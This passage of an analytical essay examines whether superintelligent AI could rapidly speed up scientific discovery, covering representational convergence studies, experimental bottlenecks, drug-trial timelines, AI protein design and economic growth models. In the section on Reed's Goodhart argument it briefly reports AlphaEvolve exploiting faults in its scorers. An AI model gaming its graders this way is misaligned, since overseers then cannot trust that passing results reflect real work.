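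One commenter on Lysford's post accepted that a machine could not learn infinitely fast, but found this only partly reassuring. Air travel, for example, makes epidemics harder to cope with by spreading viruses faster, even though aeroplanes have a top speed.

### Choosing categories for a purpose

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, distinguishes reasoning within a fixed set of categories from choosing categories that suit a purpose, which he calls *meta-rationality*. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. That answer would suit a botanist but be useless to someone who is thirsty, so even a simple fact like this depends on why someone is asking.

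Winograd had earlier written SHRDLU, a 1968 program that followed English instructions in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how its programming fixed what "red" and "block" corresponded to, and included a rule that two blocks could not be in the same place. SHRDLU never had to determine for itself what counted as a block. Most early AI programs depended on their programmers in this way, so the eggplant example was a fair criticism of them.

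This criticism applies less to language models, which usually understand the point of such questions because they have learned from millions of conversations in which people did. They can also describe a friend's mood in a sentence as specific as Lysford's own, without choosing it from a list. Lysford conceded in 2026 that machines can extract much from language, and that novel contexts had been a smaller barrier than expected. This concession weakens the contrast between Go and moods, but it does not affect the point about Semmelweis's statistics, because skill with language cannot recover a measurement that nobody took.

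### Whether complex systems are beyond any model

Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that machines could ever think in open-ended environments, make a much stronger claim than Lysford. They say that mathematics cannot represent the relevant parts of the world well enough at all. Rapaport breaks the argument of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, into steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
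2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and so is anything greater.

They call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on a long history, not just its last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information. They say a model of such a system will drift away from reality exponentially. They think an AI would need to predict its surroundings, which are also full of complex systems.

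Rapaport rejects steps 3 and 4. On step 3, he distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. On step 4, he objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility. To rule out future methods, they mainly cite physicists who doubted that any could work. They compare their conclusion to Turing's proof that no program can decide whether any given program will eventually stop, but they offer no such proof. They also cite a textbook on complex systems as an authority, but Rapaport notes that it describes such systems as "algorithmic".

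A proof that perfect models are impossible would not settle the question, because people don't have perfect models either. Human drivers cope with traffic without predicting it exactly, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that all models have to be partial, because anything that tried to take in every detail of the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

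This reply is convincing against the claim of impossibility, but it also supports Lysford. If every model has to leave things out, an AI's model will too, and sometimes it will leave out the thing that matters. Humans have the same problem, so the comparison depends on whether humans or the AI would be quicker to notice that a model is missing something and change it.

### What text and sensors reveal about the world

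A machine that learns from text is less cut off from the world than the dictionary story suggests, because the world affected what people wrote. For example, researchers had found that language models trained only on text place colour words at distances much like those people perceive between the colours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this result and also calculated distances between colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs. These distances roughly matched those in the language models.

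A simple measure suggests why. The *pointwise mutual information* of two things, a and b, compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose 1% of captions mention a sunset and 2% mention orange. If the two were unrelated, both would occur in 0.02% of captions. If they occur together in 0.5%, that is 25 times as often, and the logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). Counting sunsets and orange patches in photographs should give a similar ratio, because real sunsets are often orange. Huh and colleagues prove that in an idealised world, certain learning methods produce vectors whose similarities equal the PMI, apart from a constant. A system trained only on text and one trained only on images would then have matching similarities. The proof assumes that each caption matches exactly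 one event and each event exactly one image, which is not true of real captions.

Sensors can be surprisingly easy to add to a trained language model. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment that connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear transformation, a simple mapping from one set of vectors to another. The combined system could answer questions about pictures. They compare this with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Children born blind who later gain sight can't do this immediately, but they learn quickly, perhaps because they already know the shapes by touch.

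AI systems can now also use cameras, search the web, run programs and, in some laboratories, order experiments. Searle would call a camera's output just more symbols, and he may be right that it doesn't give the system understanding. But a camera can still supply facts that nobody has written down. It records only what it points at, so someone or something has to choose where to point it.

### Whether different models converge on the same representation

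The colour result is part of a broader proposal by Huh and colleagues that neural networks with different designs and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall; here, the shadows are text and images. If it is true, enough data of any kind would lead to the same representation, so the choice of representation is less arbitrary than BACON's hand-picked variables suggested.

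"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are better at finding the best one. Neural networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented as most similar, then did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average share of the ten that appear on both lists, so 1 is perfect agreement and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and in a separate test of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also represented images more similarly to each other. But agreement between language and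 vision models reached only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the gap from perfect agreement is noise or a sign of major differences.

Later studies have disagreed about how to interpret such numbers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can look more alike than they are. Larger models have longer vectors, which produce more similarity by chance on some measures. They also have more layers, so a researcher who compares every pair of layers across two models and reports the best match is more likely to find a good one by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, then counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

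On CKA, a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the data at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and how well it matches vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

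Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the agreement about neighbours with far more data. With only 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model may both pick a car as the nearest neighbour of another car because there is nothing closer. With 15 million, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The average overlap between their lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So images and text lead to similar broad categories, but to different arrangements within them. More detailed captions helped only up to about 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newest language models also no longer followed the trend toward closer agreement with vision.

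Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies conflict mostly because some used stricter tests than others. Two models can give every item the same neighbours but place them at different distances, so the same pair of models can pass one test and fail another. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items also have to be much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Gröger and colleagues' correction can hide a real trend, because it applies to the best match among many layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that nobody has yet settled whether whole representations converge.

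Some of the similarity between language models' internal representations may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models before and after training and found that the untrained ones were more alike, scoring 0.864 on CKA, a measure of representational similarity, against 0.612 for the trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design and from receiving the same inputs. The trained models also tended to be most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

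Together, these results are fairly good evidence that representations converge on broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they converge on one detailed picture of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations align as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what they are converging toward.

### What convergence would show

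Even complete convergence would not prove that the models' representations are about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a system enters a certain internal state whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it might correctly represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. The state's causes alone don't determine which. If two systems had the same pattern of states, both readings would fit each of them, so their agreement wouldn't show which reading is right.

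On one view, an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the function of tracking. Suppose a system uses a state to decide when to throw a stick, and this works only with dogs. The state then represents dogs, and it is mistaken when a horse triggers it. On this view, to find out what a model represents, researchers would have to study how it uses its internal states in particular tasks, as well as how similar those states are to another model's.

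Convergence would support the argument about searching idea space in one respect, because it would suggest that regularities in the data largely determine which categories are useful. But a representation learned this way would still come from what people had photographed, measured or written about. Several models trained on the Vienna hospital's statistics could have converged perfectly without any of them representing contaminated hands. Similarly, ten different programs given the phlogiston chemists' descriptions might well have reached the same conclusion as STAHL about charcoal.

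Agreement among AI systems on how to represent the world could even slow discovery, because they would tend to overlook the same variables. Separate research groups can correct one another partly because they pay attention to different things.

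## How far experiments limit the pace of discovery

If most open questions in science depend on new measurements, a superintelligence would spend much of its time waiting for laboratories to make them. Premise 3, that a searcher can test candidates without long waits, would then be false for much of discovery.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has the parts of a tiny device that can build better devices. Kelly expected very little to happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared.

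His main example is ageing. He argues that an AI could read every paper on the subject without learning how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. Experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time. To find out whether a treatment makes mice live longer, a researcher has to wait for the mice to die, which takes two or three years. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, and those experiments would be no faster.

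Kelly's argument rules out instant discovery but not a century of progress in ten years, so it doesn't support his conclusion that readers can relax. He grants that AI could speed up science significantly and might ask questions no human would ask. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of the essay, he adds that imagination and persistence often matter more in science than IQ. Persistence is a weak objection to AI, though, because a machine can repeat a failed experiment all night.

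Part of the scenario he mocked has also come true. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins quickly, which saves a great deal of laboratory work. But it could learn to do so only because biologists had already spent half a century working out protein structures by experiment.

### When several theories fit the evidence

Existing data can also leave a question open because theories that disagree about the world can fit the same evidence equally well, a problem called *underdetermination*. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, gives the example of quantum mechanics. On one account, a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. On another, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. On a third, the wave collapses at random to a single result. No known experiment could distinguish the first two. Raye says that all three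 make identical predictions, but some collapse theories predict slight differences that physicists are trying to detect. Which account is right matters little for the pace of invention, since someone designing a chip needs only the predictions.

In practice, an experiment cannot test a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong. For example, when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, Le Verrier's calculations could not show that an undiscovered planet caused the first discrepancy and an error in Newton's law of gravity caused the second.

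Questions about cause and effect can be just as hard to settle. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are short of some vitamin. Of these, 100 have a certain illness, compared with 80 of the other 800. The shortage may cause the illness, or the illness may use up the vitamin. Both explanations fit the numbers, and they would fit a million more records in the same proportions. But they lead to different predictions for a similar group given the vitamin from the start. If the shortage causes the extra cases, there should be about 100 cases instead of 180. If the illness causes the shortage, there should still be 180. Raye cites results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which show that no amount of observation alone can distinguish certain causal structures. In such cases, researchers have to intervene and then wait for the outcome.

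Clever analysis can sometimes replace an experiment. Some people inherit genes that lower their level of a vitamin, and an illness can't change the genes a person was born with. If these people fall ill more often, the shortage is probably a cause of the illness. Epidemiologists began to use this method widely only in the 2000s. A better thinker might have found it earlier, or might find similar methods now.

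### Learning more from each observation

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the same data. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where people with Einstein's ability are a thousand times as common as in reality. The stars begin to flicker in code, and the first message delivers about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. More messages follow at intervals of ten years. They are pictures of another universe, and after three of them people have worked out much of its physics. The senders live so slowly that half a billion years of human thought takes up three of their days, and they never suspect how much the humans have learned.

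Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits how much can be learned from it, since one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But about 20 bits can be enough to pick one theory out of a million equally likely ones, and a short video contains many millions of bits. So Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

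But the bits have to depend on the thing being studied. titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on reveals almost nothing. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which does not affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder, so a video of two apples falling side by side looks like evidence that they do not attract each other. To measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed special equipment, with very heavy lead balls and a case to keep out draughts. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post were computer-generated, so they did not depend on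 general relativity.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses the AI considered, and titotal accepts that an AI could have got from the historical experiments to the laws of physics much faster than people did. An AI could list many theories of gravity and still need measurements from something like Cavendish's balance to know which one to rely on.

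A better reasoner could also choose better experiments. If an experiment has two possible results and the searcher expects one of them with probability p, the average information it provides, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes-or-no experiment yields 1 bit of information on average when the two answers are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when the chance of a yes is 1%. A scientist who tests one at a time ideas that each have a 1% chance of being right therefore learns about a twelfth as much per experiment as one who can divide the possibilities evenly.

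Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests. A cleverer method takes ten:

1. Number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so that each has a ten-digit label of ones and zeros.
2. For each of the ten positions, mix together all the compounds with a one in that position.
3. Test the ten mixtures. Write a one for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a zero for each that doesn't, and the result is the label of the right compound.

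All ten tests can run on the same night. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might get from ten experiments what a lesser one would get from a thousand. That is true in this example, but only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, and the same method wouldn't work on patients because no doctor could give someone 512 drugs at once.

*Think Twice* also proposes making experiments faster and smaller, and running more of them at once. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also lists inventions that came long after they were possible, such as the hot-air balloon, which the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made but which had its first famous flight in 1783. Such cases show that a lack of thought has sometimes delayed an invention, but they were selected to make that point, and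 the essay does not count the inventions that had to wait for a measurement. Its other historical example is the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons arrived or matured within six years. But the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and built entire factories, so it is better evidence that money and labour can speed up experiments than that thinking can replace them.

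The best argument in *Think Twice* is that researchers can reuse a model once they have tested it. Engineers do not build a hundred trial bridges to find one that stands up, because earlier experiments established how steel behaves. A simulated cell would need checking against real ones, as Kelly says, but if it passed, it could replace millions of later experiments, at least on cells much like those in the checks.

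### A speed limit for a single project

This dispute is partly about quantities. Let t be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, with the rest going on experiments. If thinking becomes s times faster and experiments take up e times less time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (t/s + (1 − t)/e).

If thinking takes 90% of a research project's time and experiments take the other 10%, making the thinking instantaneous speeds up the project at most 10 times. If better thinking also halves the time spent on experiments, the limit is 20 times. But if thinking takes only half the project's time, making it instantaneous just doubles the speed. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

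| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking instantaneous | Thinking instantaneous, experiments halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Past a certain point, thinking faster saves little time. If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments the rest, a machine that thinks a million times faster than people finishes only about 8% sooner than one that thinks a hundred times faster. Halving the experiments would shorten the project far more. Yudkowsky's reply to Kelly is about a machine that thinks better, so Kelly's argument remains strong against one that only thinks faster.

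The formula gives different answers for different fields, because t is close to 100% in pure mathematics and much lower in medicine. It also applies to one project at a time. If a thousand drug projects began tomorrow and each took eight years, there would be no new drugs for eight years and then perhaps hundreds. Running many projects at once requires more laboratories and patients, but no experiment has to go faster.

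### Rentosertib

The best-documented test of these limits is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a compound ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

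The rest has gone more slowly. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company found the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. The news site AJMC adds that the first small tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began. Together these give roughly the following timeline:

| Stage | Approximate dates | Length |
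|---|---|---|
| From target to compound | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Safety studies and first tests in people | To mid-2022 | 12 months |
| Phase 2 trial and preparation for Phase 3 | To September 2026 | 51 months |
| Recruiting Phase 3 patients | To November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| Treating the last patients for a year | To November 2029 (planned) | 12 months |
| Analysis, application and review | To September 2030 (planned) | 10 months |

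The whole project would take 129 months. If the design stage had taken three to five years, the project would have taken 147 to 171 months, so AI has made it about 1.1 to 1.3 times faster. Eliminating the 18-month design stage entirely would make the project only about 1.2 times faster than it is now. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" once there is a compound to test.

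Much of this time has little to do with biology. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo, and researchers measured the effect on their lungs after 12 weeks, a small part of the 51 months. Phase 3 will need 320 patients from about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each site has to recruit only one patient every four months. Better organisation could save years. But the Phase 3 patients take the drug for 52 weeks, and giving it to 52 patients for a week each would not produce the same evidence. The two treatment periods add up to 64 weeks, so even if everything else took no time, the project could run less than nine times faster.

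A chemical in the blood that predicted lung damage early could shorten the year of treatment. But researchers could trust it only after following patients long enough to see whether its predictions came true. Phase 3 will collect data on participants' proteins, which might help with later drugs.

The clinical trials, which show whether the drug works, are the slow part of the project. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, and about 80 is enough to make a difference to a patient. This is encouraging, but 18 patients are too few to establish that the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first Phase 3 patient had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

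### Proteins that bind to a target

Tests of new proteins are much quicker. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and biologists can measure in a laboratory whether a designed protein, called a binder, does this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a binder from scratch used to take months per target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed binders for several targets in a 48-hour session. They could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running for the whole session.

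OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 designed proteins to bind to chosen targets by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose which designs to test. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though a fair comparison would need the same targets. In an easier task, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of existing small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound.

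A success rate of 11% may sound poor, but it hardly slows the search. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the chance of at least one success among n designs is

1 − 0.891ⁿ.

Twenty designs give a 90% chance of at least one binder. At a success rate of 19%, eleven would be enough. Since a laboratory can test all twenty together, the higher rate saves nine samples but almost no time. Higher success rates matter much more when each test is slow. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and each failure can take years. Measuring how well a protein binds does not show whether it is safe or works as a treatment.

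Machines can also speed up laboratory work. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 planned experiments for an automated laboratory and used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The Decoder notes that these results all came from one protein and one production system. In a trial with twelve other proteins, a common test detected only six. People also still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. The experiment nevertheless removed much of the delay between getting a result and starting the next test, a delay that is easy to mistake for the time an experiment needs.

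### A new DNA pattern with no known function

Some discoveries can begin without new measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in viruses that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Together the agents worked for almost 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. They could work that fast because biologists had already spent decades sequencing the DNA.

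*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported in early October that nobody yet knew what the CRISPR-like system does. Finding out will probably take experiments, such as putting the genes into living cells and seeing what changes. The history of CRISPR shows how long it can take to learn what such a system does. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005 three groups compared sequences on computers and found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence system. An experiment with yoghurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007.

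Waiting for a decisive experiment took up less than half of those twenty years. For much of the period, too few viral sequences were available for comparison, and few people were looking. A fast searcher might have had the idea soon after the data appeared, but might still have needed about as long as the yoghurt researchers to test it.

Credit for the 2026 discovery is in dispute. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make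 a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same pattern separately, which would suggest that the data made it fairly easy to find. If the search drew on the Copenhagen work, the discovery took longer than the reported 21 hours. In either case, the 21 hours do not include finding out what the system does.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI company would fail if it tried to escape these delays by automating its own research and building a superintelligence inside a data centre before turning to medicine and everything else. The plan might seem workable because experiments in AI research are mostly programs, delayed only by the wait for computing power. But according to the paper, an isolated AI would get better at its own tests while learning much less about the tasks those tests were supposed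 to represent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most work, the data they would need for practice do not exist. The internet is full of finished computer code, but what it has about negotiating or running a company is mostly description and advice.
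3. A system that learns more from each example does not solve this, because there are no examples to learn from.
4. Simulation does not solve it either. The AI could not check a simulation of something it did not yet understand. Some of the facts, such as which product customers will prefer, do not exist until people make their choices.
5. So a general superintelligence would have to develop through use in the world, which is slow and expensive.

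Reed compares training language models on most tasks to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also cites a finding that, on a popular programming test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. This resembles AlphaEvolve's tendency to exploit faults in its scorers, and it happened even though automatic tests work unusually well in programming.

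Steps 2 and 3 go too far. A machine that has never negotiated can still learn about bargaining from court records, novels and transcripts, much as people do before their first job. Reed considers the reply that an AI might only need to become a very fast learner before it left the data centre. He answers that its designers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. But they could train the system on some of the problems they already have, then test how quickly it learned the others. This would not prove that it could learn everything, but it would be a better guide than Reed allows.

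The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence about whether AI skills stay confined to easily tested work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

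This is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on work that no automatic checker can grade. It is strong evidence against the idea that AI would remain good only at code and benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against Reed's main claim, because huge numbers of people were using the companies' models during those months, and the companies could pay professionals for examples and feedback. Reed predicts that capabilities will grow through this kind of contact with the world. But the rise suggests that such contact need not be slow.

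Freelance projects are also easier than the cases that worry Reed. Each comes with a brief and the necessary files, so a client has already decided what to ask for. An agent that can produce a good advertisement to order might still be unable to choose which product to advertise. A direct test of Reed's argument would cut off a company's supply of new outside data on a certain date, let its models improve themselves for a year, and then give them new kinds of work. Customers would decide whether the results were worth paying for.

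## Whether faster search produces accelerating growth

A machine that searched ten times as fast as people might make discoveries ten times as fast, but this would raise the pace only once. For growth to accelerate, as Good's intelligence explosion requires, each batch of discoveries has to bring the next one sooner. Economists have studied a human version of this problem for decades, because the number of researchers has risen greatly while growth in rich countries has stayed roughly steady or slowed.

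### Ideas as combinations of older ideas

Many economists treat a new idea as a combination of old ones. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. With 100 old ideas, there are 4,950 pairs. If a combination can include any number of them, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

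Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) presents a theory of growth in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. Each new idea can be combined with others in turn, so there are soon more possible combinations than anyone can investigate. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by the work of turning them into something usable.

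Most combinations are also worthless. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) repeats a remark, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most are like "chicken ice cream". In Jones's model, each combination, or recipe, has a value drawn at random from a distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is roughly 1/K, whatever the distribution. Records become rarer as the search goes on, so growth depends on how large each improvement is.

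In an exponential distribution, high values quickly become rare. The best of K draws then has an expected value of about

average value × (ln K + 0.58).

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected best recipe, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^30 | 70 times |
| 200 | 10^60 | 139 times |
| 400 | 10^120 | 278 times |

Going from 100 ingredients to 200 multiplies the number of recipes by 10^30 but only doubles the value of the best one. Faster search alone raises that value even less. If people had tried 10^30 recipes and a machine then tried a million times as many, the value of the best would rise from about 70 times the average to about 84 times. Steady growth is still possible, because the value of the best recipe grows by 2% a year if the number of ingredients does.

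How much the best recipe improves with more search depends on the distribution of recipe values. Extremely high values are much more common in a Pareto distribution. For example, if the chance that a recipe's value exceeds x is 1/x², the best recipe improves roughly as the square root of the number of draws, and going from 100 ingredients to 200 makes it about 10^15 times better. If recipes have a maximum possible value, the search soon gets close to it and gains almost nothing after that.

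Nobody can observe the values of undiscovered ideas, but the history of innovation offers evidence about their distribution. Under a Pareto distribution, ideas that beat the previous best are large improvements, so a constant number of them each year is enough for steady growth, whereas under an exponential distribution the improvements are small and steady growth requires more of them each year. Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which favours an exponential distribution. But people may also patent and publish more for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas.

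### Who evaluates all the recipes

In Jones's model, researchers who add an ingredient learn the value of every recipe that contains it. Adding the 101st ingredient therefore means evaluating another 10^30 recipes. A computer that evaluated a billion billion recipes a second would need about 40,000 years, and the 102nd ingredient would take it twice as long. Jones's assumption makes sense only if researchers can dismiss nearly all recipes without trying them.

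AI might be good at exactly this. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a guide to which combinations are worth trying. A researcher with access to m existing ideas can form 2^m combinations, and makes discoveries at a rate proportional to

((2^m)^θ − 1) / θ.

The number θ (theta) measures how well the researcher can exploit the huge number of combinations. When θ is close to zero, the rate is simply proportional to m, as if the researcher could only change one part of a known idea at a time. Better predictions raise θ, and even a small rise makes a large difference:

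| θ | Rate with access to 100 ideas | Rate with access to 200 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 69 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 10,230 | 10.5 million |

If θ stays above zero by any fixed amount, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI. θ then falls back to zero, and AI that predicts good combinations speeds up growth only temporarily. They find this version appealing partly because neither the model nor any real economy could sustain growth rates that rose forever. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but it isn't evidence about how well AI will predict good combinations.

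Researchers still have to test the combinations that AI predicts are promising. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by the same three economists, treats AI as a way to decide which expensive tests to run first. Their *Superhuman Science* shows that better predictions can increase or decrease the demand for tests. A company might need fewer tests to find one good drug, or it might have so many promising candidates that more tests become worth paying for.

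Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much faster an agent can make progress by choosing better tests. In the paper's simulations, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with some probability and otherwise picks one at random. An agent that picks the best one 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however hard the task is. If half of all hypotheses are good, the better agent is about 1.7 times as fast.

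But the limit of nine follows from assuming that the weaker agent finds the best hypothesis one time in ten, which is very good for a difficult problem. When the weaker agent found it less than once in a thousand tries, the limit rose to 1,000, and the stronger agent finished up to 82 times as fast.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, splits research productivity into four factors, which are choosing questions, forming ideas, designing candidates and testing them. He multiplies the four and says that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole, but multiplication does not capture this well. It implies that making design ten times more productive makes research ten times more productive, however slow the tests are. The gain is much smaller when every candidate has to wait for a clinical trial. Oettl's comparison with software is more convincing, since nearly all four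 stages of software development can happen on a computer.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but sustaining them eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. They found the same pattern across various industries, products and companies.

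Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a similar decline in medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

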